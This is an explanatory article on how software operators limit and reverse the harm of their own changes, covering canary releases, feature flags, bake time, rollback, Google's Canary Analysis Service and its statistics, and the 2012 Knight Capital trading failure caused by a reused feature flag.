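# Canary releases, feature flags and rollback in software deployment

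## How software changes are released, limited and reversed

Operators of large software services use canary releases, feature flags and rollback to limit the harm their own changes can do. A company that runs a search engine, a payment system or a cloud-computing service may change its software many times a day. Testing catches many faults before they reach customers, but not all, so operators assume that some changes will cause problems. They apply each change to a small part of the system first, watch that part for trouble, and keep a way to undo the change. In a staged rollout, they release the change to successively larger parts of the system, with a check between steps.

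Google's *Introduction* to its book on running large services attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, but does not give the data behind the figure. Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives part of the explanation in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, written in a personal capacity. Operators protect a service by running spare copies of its parts. One machine that is down for a month each year gives about 92% availability. Two such machines, either of which can carry the load, give 99.3% if they fail independently. If operators install the same bad change on both at once, the machines fail together and availability falls back to 92%.

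Much of the vocabulary comes from site reliability engineering, Google's name for having software engineers run its services and automate the work that system administrators used to do by hand. Google started doing this in 2003 with a team of seven. The term "canary" comes from the caged birds that miners carried underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people. According to *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018), the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed this use of the birds in 1913.

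### Code, configuration and stored data

An online shop that rewrites its code for calculating delivery charges can deploy the new code on one day and release the feature on another. Deploying the code means installing it on the machines that serve customers, and releasing the feature means letting customers use it. A feature flag is a setting, which the program reads while it runs, that turns a piece of code on or off for chosen users or places. AWS's *Implement change* explains that a team can use a flag to deploy a feature while it is off, turn it on later for a few customers or for everyone, and turn it off again without reinstalling the old software.

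A kill switch is a control that operators keep ready to disable a feature or rule quickly in an emergency. It may simply be a flag with a well-known name. Flags and kill switches both rely on the new setting reaching every machine and on the program still working with the feature off. What a flag does on a given machine also depends on the code that machine is running.

Rewriting the delivery calculation is a code change. If the shop instead raises the order value above which delivery is free, it makes a configuration change, which alters the settings or data that running software reads without adding new code. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*, an account of how the company updates its Azure cloud, says configuration changes usually have less dramatic effects than code changes. But it treats none of them as safe, because a new setting can activate an unnoticed defect in the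 code. AWS puts settings and flags through the same kind of staged checks as code, but in a separate pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that carries a change to customers. The separation is practical because, according to AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback*, a team that ships code, settings and patches as one bundle has to reverse them all if any of them is faulty.

Unlike both, stored data can prevent the shop from simply going back to the old version. If the new delivery code writes its records in a new format, the old code may be unable to read them. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a case in which servers move from one format to another, and rollback succeeds only because the restored version can read both. Brooker points out that returning to the old version does not undo the damage once a change has corrupted, lost or leaked data. He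 applies this point to temporary stores, queued requests and half-finished jobs as well as databases. Often the shop can only take a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action that cannot be erased. For example, it can send refunds to customers it has overcharged.

A change to a cloud service can act on its data plane, which serves users' requests, or its control plane, which administers the service. For example, starting a new virtual machine is control-plane work, while the running machine belongs to the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces both terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. Control planes are more complicated, and AWS expects them to fail more often. It therefore designs data planes to keep working from their existing state when the control plane is unavailable,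 a property that AWS's *Static stability* describes. This design does not help when a working control plane distributes a bad setting everywhere. Reinstalling old software is also control-plane work, so a control-plane outage can prevent operators from repairing the service that way.

### One change, from review to full release

The most detailed public account of an ordinary change is a 2020 article by the AWS engineer Clare Liguori, which AWS (2021) reprinted in comments to the US standards agency NIST. At AWS, a colleague must approve the delivery code before it goes any further. This is the last human approval, and the reviewer considers both whether the code is correct and whether the team could safely undo the change. Automated tests then check small pieces of code against simulated versions of the systems they depend on. Other automated tests use the whole service as a customer would,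 in a series of test environments. The last environment resembles the live service, including its alarms, as closely as AWS can manage.

Tests cover only the conditions that engineers thought of. Google's *Canarying Releases* notes that test environments never match the live service exactly and that tests probably miss some situations. The next step is therefore to try the change on real customers. The canary is the small part of the system that receives the change first, and operators compare it with a control population of unchanged machines or users. Terminology varies between companies. AWS calls this step "one-box" because the new code goes to a single machine or its equivalent, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its location. Microsoft uses "canary" for whole regions of its cloud, where it runs some of its own services alongside those of invited customers.

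An operator who monitors only the service as a whole can miss a failing canary. In Google's example, 5% of traffic goes to a version that fails 20% of requests, so the overall error rate is 1%, which may look like ordinary noise. The operator has to measure the canary separately, as AWS does by setting alarms on the one box. Deciding whether the canary is performing worse than the control group is a separate statistical problem. The comparison also assumes that the canary resembles the rest of the system and that the two groups are isolated from each other. But they often share databases and networks, so a bad canary can slow the control group too and hide the difference between them.

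If the canary looks healthy, the operator waits to give faults time to appear. This waiting period after a step is called bake time. A typical AWS pipeline waits at least one hour after each one-box step, at least 12 hours after the first region, and at least two to four hours after each later group of regions. A change takes four or five business days to reach the whole world. Waiting doesn't help if nobody uses the new code, so AWS also requires a minimum amount of activity, such as 100 requests of a particular type. Microsoft wants its waiting periods to cover the full range of load, since office workers may log on in the morning and gamers in the evening.

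Brooker finds that waiting after a deployment, known as bake time, rests on two assumptions. The first is that faults appear some time after deployment, and the second is that they appear soon enough for a tolerable wait to catch a good share of them. He readily accepts the first but is more doubtful about the second. As a counterexample, he cites a long outage at the games company Roblox, which he attributes to a design fault that had been dormant for a long time. No bake time that a business would accept would catch such a fault.

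After the wait, the change moves outward through rings, which are named groups of machines or customers in a staged rollout. AWS calls them "waves". AWS starts with a quiet region, where a fault would affect few customers, and then updates a busy one, where customers will probably exercise all the new code. It then updates several regions in parallel, but within each region it still updates one Availability Zone (a separate group of data centers) or one cell (a complete, independent copy of a service that serves only some of its customers) at a time. Microsoft uses its middle stage to expose the change to more varieties of hardware. Rings are meant to keep the blast radius small, meaning the share of users, machines or data that one fault can reach, but they do so only if faults don't spread beyond the ring where they start.

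At any point during a release, an alarm on errors, delays or machine health can trigger a rollback, the return of software or configuration to an earlier version. AWS automates rollbacks, and according to Liguori, they are often under way before the engineer on duty has begun to look at the problem. Automatic rollback depends on someone having chosen the right alarms in advance, and on the old version still working after any changes the new one has made.

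Both companies also keep a faster route for emergencies. For an urgent fix, AWS shortens the bake times but keeps the steps, and asks its most senior engineers to examine the change. Microsoft can change all of Azure at once, for instance to close a critical security hole. Both say such cases are very rare. These are the companies' own descriptions of how they intend to work, and neither gives figures for how many bad changes each step stops.

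### Going back or going forward

An operator who has released a bad change can roll back, or can roll forward, which means releasing a corrected version. Rolling forward requires someone to find the defect, fix it and deploy the fix while customers wait, and Google judges that this will almost certainly prolong the harm. Sachto (2022), who draws on her work at Google Cloud, gives similar advice in *Are your SLOs realistic?* She writes that in most cases rolling back, or diverting traffic to healthy regions, relieves users much faster than a patch, although the cause remains.

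That advice works only if there is a good version to go back to. If the old code cannot read the new data, rolling forward may be the only choice. Even without an obvious format conflict, a rollback may leave the system in a different state from the one it was in before the change. The engineers of Amazon's DynamoDB database make this point in a paper that Willison (2022) quotes, and they add that teams often forget to test the rollback procedure. To address this, they roll new software back as a test before every deployment.

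The speed of a rollback depends on how the new version was deployed. In a rolling deployment, the operator updates the software on a few machines at a time. A typical AWS service updates at most 33% of its machines in a region at once, so that the rest can carry the load. Rolling back repeats this process, which takes time. To shorten it, some AWS teams roll back 33% of machines at a time, even though they deploy to only 5% at a time.

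Blue/green deployment uses two complete copies of the system, one serving customers and one idle. (Google calls the copy serving customers green, while Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* calls it blue.) The operator installs the new version on the idle copy and switches traffic to it. To roll back, the operator switches the traffic back. This requires twice the equipment, at least while the change is in progress.

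A sudden switch also leaves no control population, so the operator can compare the service only with its own past. Google warns that such comparisons are hard to trust because usage changes so much over time, for example between a weekend and a Monday. An operator with two copies of the service can avoid this problem by moving traffic across slowly, which makes blue/green deployment a kind of canary. This still doesn't protect stored data. If both copies write to one database, switching the traffic back leaves any bad records in place.

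### The arithmetic of exposure

Google's example of the 5% canary generalizes to a rough formula. For a service with a steady flow of requests,

damage ≈ requests per minute × share exposed × failure rate × minutes until reversal × cost per failure.

Suppose the shop calculates 10,000 delivery charges a minute. The new code fails on 20% of them, each failure costs 50 cents in lost sales, and the shop takes 30 minutes to notice and reverse the change. Releasing the change to everyone would cause 10,000 × 0.2 × 30 = 60,000 failures and cost $30,000, while releasing it to 1% of traffic would cause 600 failures and cost $300.

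This comparison assumes, as Google's simple model does, that the shop notices the fault equally fast in both cases. It may notice the fault more slowly with the canary, because at 1% exposure the overall error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. But even if reversal took three times as long, the damage would be only $900, and the faulty canary would have to run for 50 hours to cost as much as the full release did in half an hour. Brooker says explicitly that releasing in steps limits the reach of a failure without changing its probability.

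The formula has more serious limits. Google lists some of the simplifications in its model, which assumes uniform load and counts only unavailability, so it excludes data leaks. The harm from a leak does not grow at a fixed rate, and restoring the old version does not end it. The share exposed can also be misleading. A single canary machine may make up 1% of the machines but have permission to delete the whole customer database. For that kind of fault, the relevant share is the proportion of data the machine can delete, which is 100%.

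### Detecting, reverting and recovering

"Minutes until reversal" combines two periods. Time to detect runs from the start of the harm until the operator knows of it, and time to revert runs from then until the old version or setting is back in place. Neither period shows when the problem is fully fixed for customers. Time to recover runs from the start of the harm until the service works normally and its data are sound.

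Suppose the shop's new code starts overcharging some customers at 10:00. An alarm sounds at 10:12, the old code is back on every machine by 10:30, and staff finish correcting the affected orders at 17:00. The time to detect is 12 minutes, the time to revert is 18 minutes, and the time to recover is seven hours. A faster rollback would have reduced the number of wrong orders, but staff would still have had to correct the rest.

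Detecting a faulty release and reversing it both take time, and speeding up one does not speed up the other. Sachto notes that if a monitoring system takes five minutes to process its logs, every alert based on those logs arrives five minutes late. Automation can shorten the reversal, though she adds that even automatically diverting traffic needs time to take effect.

Operators measure recovery time between different start and end points. Sachto measures repair from the time a person sees the alert until users are happy. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, the software company's internal guide, measures recovery from when customers are first harmed until the harm is mitigated, which need not include repairing data. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations and statistical analysis to argue that mean recovery times are a poor guide to whether an operator is improving. For a single outage,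 the better source is usually the post-mortem, the operator's written account of the causes, timeline and repairs. In a post-mortem, however, "resolved" may mean only that the old version is running again.

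## Google's Canary Analysis Service: how a canary reaches a verdict

Google's rollout tools use one shared program, the Canary Analysis Service (CAS), to evaluate canaries. In 2018, Davidovič and Beyer wrote that CAS evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day, including new software, configuration changes and new data sets. CAS compares measurements from the canary with those from a control population and returns a result. The rollout tool, not CAS, then makes any changes to the live system.

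### From the rollout tool to a verdict

Suppose the online shop releases its new delivery code through this system. The rollout tool installs the code on only three servers. It sends CAS a request that lists the three canary servers, ten unchanged servers as the control population, and the period to compare. The shop's engineers have written their instructions in general terms, such as "fetch the error rate", and CAS turns each instruction into one query for the canary and another for the control. The tool can therefore use any group of servers as a canary without anyone setting one aside in advance. If the request gives no end time, CAS chooses one. In practice, CAS needs at least five minutes of data.

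Each check uses a statistical test to compare one measurement, such as the crash rate or the share of requests that fail, between the two groups. The test returns PASS or FAIL. If every check passes, the rollout tool continues. Otherwise, the whole evaluation fails, and the tool can restore the old version or call a person. The overall result arrives a few seconds to a few minutes after the comparison period ends.

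The tool submits its request in one call and collects the result in another, so CAS can resume an unfinished evaluation after a crash. Because of this, CAS still answered all its requests when a bug in a library made every CAS process crash every five to ten minutes.

CAS deliberately returns no probability or confidence score. Davidovič and Beyer argue that with a score, each rollout tool would have to set its own threshold for acting, and that some scores would come from rules of thumb with no statistical meaning. The drawback is that a canary that fails narrowly gets the same result as one that crashes constantly. By contrast, Meta is extending the results of its own system, Service Health Checker, to show how badly and how widely a measurement breached its limit, so that a pipeline can respond in proportion, according to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues,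 2026).

### Why the canary needs a matching control

CAS tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control population, not whether either group is healthy in absolute terms. Suppose the shop blocks any release whose error rate exceeds 1%. If its payment provider has trouble and 3% of requests fail on old and new code alike, the fixed limit blocks a good release. If a bad release raises the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the limit lets it through. Comparing the canary with the control would pass the first release and block the second. KL and colleagues add that comparisons automatically account for daily and weekly traffic cycles, which would otherwise require carefully tuned limits.

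A bad canary can also harm the control group through shared systems, so Google recommends checking the service against absolute measures as well, such as its service-level objectives (SLOs), the targets an operator sets for availability or speed. Davidovič and Beyer also warn that relative comparisons work badly when a measurement is normally close to zero. For example, going from one error to two is a 100% increase but may mean nothing.

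Spinnaker is an open-source release tool that Netflix and Google built. Its guide, *Best practices for configuring canary*, recommends comparing the canary with a baseline, which is a new control group running the old version, rather than with existing production servers. Existing servers may have been running for days, so their caches (temporary stores of frequently used data) are full, while a new canary starts with empty ones and may be slower for that reason alone. The baseline starts at the same time as the canary, has the same number of servers and receives the same amount and type of traffic, so the two groups differ only in version or configuration.

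Differences in server age can also hide a fault. If the new code slowly uses up memory, a canary that started an hour ago may still use less memory than production servers that have been running for a week. Comparing the canary with a newly started baseline avoids this problem.

### Choosing size, duration and metrics

If Google's 5% canary failed every request instead of 20% of them, the overall error rate would be 5%. An operator can use the same arithmetic to choose a canary small enough to run all the time. Suppose the operator promises 99.9% availability and the service achieves 99.95%. A canary with 0.05% of the traffic could fail every request without taking availability below 99.9%. But at 1,000 requests a second, the canary would receive only one request every two seconds, which may be too few to detect subtle problems.

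When a service runs on few servers, even one canary server may receive a large share of the traffic. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, describe this problem at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders. During a release, CloudKitchens added one canary server and one baseline server to those already running. The canary received 5% of the traffic when there were 18 existing servers, but 25% when there were two. The company now sets each group's share of traffic directly in the system that distributes requests, so the canary's share no longer depends on the number of servers.

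How often a team releases limits how long each canary can run. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results and make the state of the system harder to track. A team that releases 20 times a day can therefore run each canary for at most 72 minutes. The canary should also run at a busy time of day, since performance faults typically appear only under heavy load.

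A canary has to run longer when the system's work is slow. If a system takes three hours to encode a video, the canary has to run for at least three hours to finish one. The period over which a metric is measured also has to fit within the canary's duration. An errors-per-hour figure is misleading for a 30-minute canary because it can include unrelated errors from before the canary began.

Google suggests ranking candidate metrics by how well they indicate problems users would notice, and choosing perhaps no more than a dozen. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices for a website. Processor use is a weaker one, since a server can work harder without harming users. Error codes can also mislead, because a broken link posted on a popular discussion board increases "page not found" errors even though the software is working. Google also suggests judging a small first stage by clear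 signs such as crashes, and leaving subtler measurements to a later, larger stage.

An average can hide harm to a minority of users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) gives an example from Netflix, which measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a video. Two versions can have the same average delay even though one makes some viewers wait far longer. Those viewers may already have slow connections, and Netflix's engineers consider the long waits a severe fault even if they are rare. The test therefore has to compare the whole distribution of delays.

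### What a 1% canary can detect

Consider a service that receives 1,000 requests a second and sends 1% of them to a canary. The new version has a fault that makes one request in 10,000 fail. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one among *n* requests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

The canary receives ten requests a second, which gives these figures:

| | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---:|---:|
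| Requests to the canary | 6,000 | 36,000 |
| Expected failures from the fault | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Chance of at least one such failure | 45% | 97% |
| Ordinary errors, at a normal rate of 0.1% | 6 | 36 |
| Typical random variation in ordinary errors | ±2.4 | ±6 |

If the service had no other errors, an hour would almost certainly be enough to detect the fault. But with a normal error rate of 0.1%, the canary has about 36 ordinary errors in that hour, and the fault adds 3.6. Random variation alone often changes the total by six, so it can hide the fault.

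A baseline of equal size varies randomly too, so the difference between the two groups typically varies by almost nine errors. If the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of comparisons between identical versions, the alarm would catch this fault in only about 11% of one-hour canaries. To catch it 80% of the time, the canary would have to run for about 36 hours, during which the fault would cause about 130 failures.

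A 10% canary with an equally large baseline would give the same answer in 3.6 hours. It would still cause about 130 failures, because it exposes ten times as many requests per hour. For a fault like this, a larger canary saves time but does not reduce the number of failures needed to detect it. A more specific metric can reduce both the time and the failures. If the fault causes a kind of crash that almost never happens otherwise, counting only those crashes removes most of the noise, so the first few are strong evidence.

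At the other extreme, a canary may receive no requests. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a canary design for robots and other AI agents that act in the physical world, includes a software test that requires a canary with no traffic to proceed to full release. AWS's minimum activity requirement is meant to prevent a canary from passing without evidence in this way. Kayenta, Spinnaker's canary analysis tool, labels cases with too little data to compare "Nodata", according to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, and a team can make missing data count as a failure for a chosen metric.

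### False alarms and repeated checks

CAS fails an evaluation if any check fails, so each added check raises the chance of a false alarm. If 12 independent checks each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a good release fails at least one of them 46% of the time. With a 1% rate, the figure is still 11%.

To reduce these alarms, CAS records how each check has turned out in similar past changes. If a check usually fails for a particular program, CAS treats the failure as normal and ignores it. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge the risk that CAS will eventually stop flagging a dangerous fault if a team keeps retrying the release. When a metric has no history and CAS cannot build one from earlier evaluations, CAS starts with the most lenient treatment.

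Kayenta combines the checks into a score instead. If nine out of ten metrics pass, the score is 90. As starting points, Spinnaker suggests stopping if any run scores below 75 and requiring at least 95 on the final run. If all metrics have equal weight, one failure out of ten on the final run blocks the release, but one out of 20 gives exactly 95 and the release passes, even if the failed metric is the error rate. Spinnaker therefore lets teams mark a metric as critical, so that a failure on it reduces the whole score to zero.

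Repeating a test during the canary causes a similar problem. Engineers check the results repeatedly so they can stop a bad release early, but an ordinary statistical test has its stated false-alarm rate only if they use it once. Lindon and colleagues observed Netflix developers doing this "peeking", which produced too many false alarms. They replaced the ordinary test with a sequential test, which keeps its false-alarm rate however often developers check the results.

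The new test draws a margin of error around the share of observations below each possible value. For *n* observations and a permitted error probability α, the ordinary and sequential margins are

ordinary: √[ln(2/α) / 2n]

sequential: 0.85 √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n].

With 6,000 observations and α of 5%, the ordinary margin is about 1.8 percentage points and the sequential one about 3.6. The sequential margin is wider because it allows the operator to check the results at any time and stop as soon as a large fault is clear. In one Netflix canary, the sequential test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it detected a drop in successful video starts after about 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Both cases are successes from a service with heavy traffic, so they do not show how quickly the method would find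 a rare fault or work on a small service.

False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents where users ignored a failed canary and released broken software, many of which they attribute to mistrust of complex automation. KL and colleagues consider a check that often fails without a real problem worse than no check.

Teams can test the canary analysis itself before they rely on it. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley recommend running it on two copies of the same version, which should always pass, and on a deliberately faulty version, which should fail. (Eran Davidovich, of the navigation company Waze, is not the Štěpán Davidovič who wrote Google's paper.) In a pipeline it was still testing, Waze had a person confirm each result before the full release.

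### Automated canary analysis in 2025 and 2026

The basic method has changed little since 2018. Operators still compare a small changed group with an unchanged one and let software act on the result. The *Kayenta* page in the documentation for Argo Rollouts, another open-source release tool, gives an example in which a canary and a fresh baseline run side by side for an hour before Kayenta compares them.

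Kayenta uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the measurements from both groups together and checks whether those from one group tend to rank higher. CloudKitchens also started with this test, because it gave the fewest false alarms on the company's data. It later added Fisher's exact test, which works better with small numbers. For example, if the canary fails five of 100 requests and the baseline fails none of 100, Fisher's test gives a probability of about 3% that all five failures would land in the canary by chance.

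CloudKitchens stopped rolling back after every failed check because unreliable metrics caused too many unnecessary rollbacks. It now has three levels of check. A failed "critical" check triggers an immediate rollback, while a failed "warn" check pages an engineer, who decides whether the problem is real. The company only records the results of a "debug" check, and promotes the check if it proves reliable.

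At Meta, every code and configuration change to the live system must pass the Service Health Checker. Most pipelines roll back automatically after a failure, while others pause and call an engineer. Each service starts with default checks on crashes, errors, processor use and memory, and most teams never change them. Engineers can skip a check on the smallest canaries, where there is too little data for a useful comparison. They can also replay a proposed check against 30 days of past measurements to see which incidents it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised.

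Over one year, Meta reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers then reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. KL and colleagues do not report the rate of missed faults. That rate matters because, as they point out, engineers can always reduce false alarms by loosening a check until it catches nothing.

Meta is also testing a machine-learning model on about 5% of its services. The model estimates the chance that a deployment will fail, using information such as the deployment's size and recent check results. In early results, it recommended limits that were 30% looser without missing more faults. Meta has not yet added these recommendations to its service teams' tools.

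### Estimates of what canaries prevent

Nobody can directly observe an outage that a canary prevented. The CAS team considered randomly ignoring some failed evaluations and measuring the consequences, but decided that the severity of outages depends on too many other factors. It chose instead to study large outages that CAS could have prevented but did not, and to add the features it lacked.

Davidovič and Beyer conclude that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need a post-mortem. They also report that groups at Google that do not use CAS write noticeably more post-mortems. Neither claim comes with detailed data, and the difference in post-mortems may instead arise because careful teams are more likely both to adopt CAS and to avoid outages in other ways.

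Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. Davidovich and Chamley, who report the estimate, do not explain how Waze calculated it, and one of them works at Waze.

CloudKitchens counts blocked releases instead. Its canaries blocked more than 1,100 releases in the third quarter of 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by 28%. Dauginis and Chen attribute the increase to improvements to the system, but worse code or more false alarms could also raise the rate of blocked releases, and they do not publish their false-alarm rate. They say only that many of the blocked releases could have affected users, so the 1,100 is not a count of prevented outages.

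### Faults that canaries miss

Some harm appears too slowly for a short canary to catch, and bake time has the same weakness. KL and colleagues describe faults that become visible only after hours of traffic, while other releases wait in the queue behind the canary.

Other faults occur only with an unusual input or a particular sequence of events. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a Meta service that ranks recommendations. When a request timed out, the service cancelled it but left part of the work running, which could crash the server. Ordinary traffic rarely caused that sequence when the change was introduced. The fault appeared later, when engineers replayed recorded requests to test other changes. A canary comparison can't test new code that doesn't run during the canary, such as the code behind Google Cloud's outage in June 2025.

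A canary can also harm systems outside the group the operator is watching. In another of Meta's replay tests, a changed ranking service sent malformed data to a shared prediction service, whose servers stopped working and had to be restarted. The symptoms therefore appeared in a service that nobody had changed. These were tests of unreleased software, but a canary that calls shared services can cause the same kind of failure. Nadgowda and colleagues point out that such damage need not be proportional to the share of traffic, because if one malformed request can disable a server, a small stream of requests spread over many servers can disable them all.

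CAS can make a second comparison to check services other than the one that changed. If the shop changes its website, for example, CAS can compare the database servers that handle requests from the canary website with those that handle requests from the old one. This requires the two versions of the website to use separate database servers. Meta instead uses past correlations between services to find those that a change is likely to affect, and runs their checks as well.

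A canary's metrics can miss a fault. CloudKitchens found that if a developer accidentally deletes a function that other programs call, the canary produces no measurements for that function to compare with the baseline's. Error rates and response times can also stay normal while an AI model's answers get worse. In other outages at CloudKitchens, a new data format made the canary look healthier than the baseline, because only the canary could read the new records. To catch such cases, the company now also tracks important operations end to end across services.

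## Knight Capital, August 2012: a reused feature flag and a rollback that made losses worse

An operator can run a canary with a feature flag instead of separate servers, but only if the flag does the same thing on every server. In August 2012, the US brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a flag started a new function on seven servers and, on the eighth, a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier.

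### How a feature flag works

Inside a program, a flag controls a conditional, a place where the code can take one of two paths. The online shop's new delivery calculation might use one like this:

```
if flag("new-delivery", customer, default = off):
    use the new calculation
else:
    use the old calculation
```

The flag's value can depend on who is making the request. For a 1% canary, the shop could turn the flag on for customers whose account numbers end in 00. Those customers would get the new calculation on every visit, so staff could compare their orders with everyone else's. At the food-delivery company DoorDash, programs look up a flag using details such as the user's ID or country (Chandratre and Datar, 2026, *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*).

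Developers can store these rules in a file deployed with the code. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, prefers this where possible, because the settings then go through the same tests as the code. But changing the file usually requires another deployment, which is too slow for a kill switch. A central store can send a new setting to every server while the program runs, though it can spread a mistake just as quickly.

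The program needs a default for when it can't reach the store. In the example, the default is "off". Suppose the shop turned the new calculation on for everyone a year ago but never changed the default. If the store fails and the servers have kept no copy of the last setting, they will all return to the old calculation. Chandratre and Datar found a related problem when removing flags. The default in the code may differ from the live value, so a tool that reads only the code could keep the wrong code path.

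Once everyone has the new feature, developers should remove the flag by deleting the conditional, the unused code path, its tests and the stored setting. At DoorDash, this can require coordinated changes to as many as 20 files.

### Four kinds of flag

Hodgson distinguishes flags by how long they last and how often their values need to change. At the shop, the four kinds might look like this:

| Kind | Example | Typical life |
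|---|---|---|
| Release flag | Hides the new delivery calculation until it is ready | A week or two |
| Experiment flag | Shows two checkout pages to different groups to compare sales | Hours or weeks |
| Permission flag | Gives paying members an extra feature | Often years |
| Operational flag | Turns off product recommendations when the site is overloaded | Usually short, but a kill switch may stay indefinitely |

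Changing an experiment flag during the experiment can spoil the comparison, but operators must be able to change a kill switch immediately. An online retailer that Hodgson advised kept operational flags so it could turn off many non-essential parts of its purchasing pages just before a popular product went on sale.

Teams often lose track of which kind of flag they have. Meinicke, Wong and colleagues (2020) interviewed nine flag experts for *Exploring Differences and Commonalities between Feature Flags and Configuration Options* and learned that teams usually don't record a flag's purpose. The purpose can also change. A flag that once hid an unfinished feature may later restrict that feature to premium customers. A developer who finds an old flag may therefore not know whether it is left over from a release or is a kill switch that someone will need.

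### What happened at Knight

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its order router, SMARS, took customers' orders and sent them to stock exchanges and other trading venues, often as several smaller orders. The main public account of the failure is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued as part of a settlement. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

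SMARS contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. Power Peg used a running count of shares traded to stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS. This left Power Peg with no working way to stop, and Knight did not retest it.

In 2012, Knight wrote new code for the Retail Liquidity Program, which the New York Stock Exchange planned to start on August 1. The new code reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg in the same release, so that the flag would turn on only the new code.

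Starting July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. The staged installation probably tested very little, because the exchange's program had not yet started. Like a canary server that receives no traffic, a server could appear healthy without running the new function.

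The first warnings came on August 1 at about 8:01 a.m., when SMARS processed early orders for the program. Before the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers processed the orders correctly. On the eighth, orders with the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information.

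In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders. These produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per customer order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of the fault. Only one server in eight had the old code, but this did little to limit the damage because each faulty order could generate trades indefinitely.

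Senior staff noticed the problem at the opening, when large positions built up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop new orders. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from.

While SMARS continued trading, staff tried to find and fix the fault. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that this made the problem worse, but its order does not give the time of the rollback or the share of the loss it caused.

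### Why removing the new code spread the fault

The flag's effect depended on which code a server was running:

| Code on the server | Flag off | Flag on |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Ordinary trading | Power Peg |
| New | Ordinary trading | New retail function |

The old code had been harmless before August 1 because nobody was using the flag. Removing the new code restored the old software, but orders were still arriving with the flag on. To roll back safely, Knight had to turn the flag off before removing the new code. The flag seems to have arrived with each order rather than from a central store, so turning it off would have meant blocking those orders or removing the flag from them.

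Rolling forward by copying the new code to the eighth server would also have worked, because all eight servers would then have treated the flag the same way. But staff had to know what was wrong to choose that repair. They could have disconnected SMARS from the market without a diagnosis, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

A new flag would have made the missed server far less dangerous. The old code would have ignored it, so Power Peg would have stayed off and the server would only have lacked the new function. Because Knight reused the flag in the same release that deleted Power Peg, the flag was safe only if the deletion reached every server. Knight could have deleted Power Peg in an earlier release and checked all eight servers before reusing the flag.

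The reused flag was one of several causes. The SEC also criticized Knight for not having a second check on the installation, not retesting Power Peg in 2005, and not having a control that compared orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. That comparison could have exposed the runaway trading even if nobody knew Power Peg still existed. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the SEC's first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

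### Why teams test few combinations of flags

Knight's failure involved one flag and two versions of the code, which gave four combinations. Each additional on/off flag can double the number, so *n* independent flags give 2ⁿ combinations for each version. Ten flags give 1,024, and 20 give more than a million. At one minute per combination, testing all the combinations of 20 flags would take about two years.

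The number is lower if some flags matter only when others are on. Suppose the shop has one flag for a new page design and another for a dark version of that design. The second flag has no effect while the first is off, so the two flags produce three different pages rather than four.

Hodgson thinks teams don't need to test every combination of flags, because most flags don't affect each other and most releases change only one. He recommends testing the settings the team expects to use in the live system, and the same settings with the new release's flags turned off. Some teams also test with every flag on.

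*Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office* (Schröder, Kevic and colleagues, 2022) disputes the claim that most flags don't interact. Office had about 12,000 active flags, hundreds of which depended on others, and the team had often seen untested interactions cause problems. Hundreds out of 12,000 is still a minority, so Hodgson may be right about most flags. But developers cannot easily track hundreds of dependencies, especially between flags in different parts of the program.

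Schröder and colleagues looked for these connections between flags in records of which flags Office checked as it ran. If the program checks the dark-design flag only when the new-design flag is on, the new-design flag probably controls whether the program reaches the dark-design check. More than 90% of the connections their method reported were correct. The method finds only this kind of dependency, so it can miss a conflict between two flags that the program always checks but that make incompatible changes to the same data.

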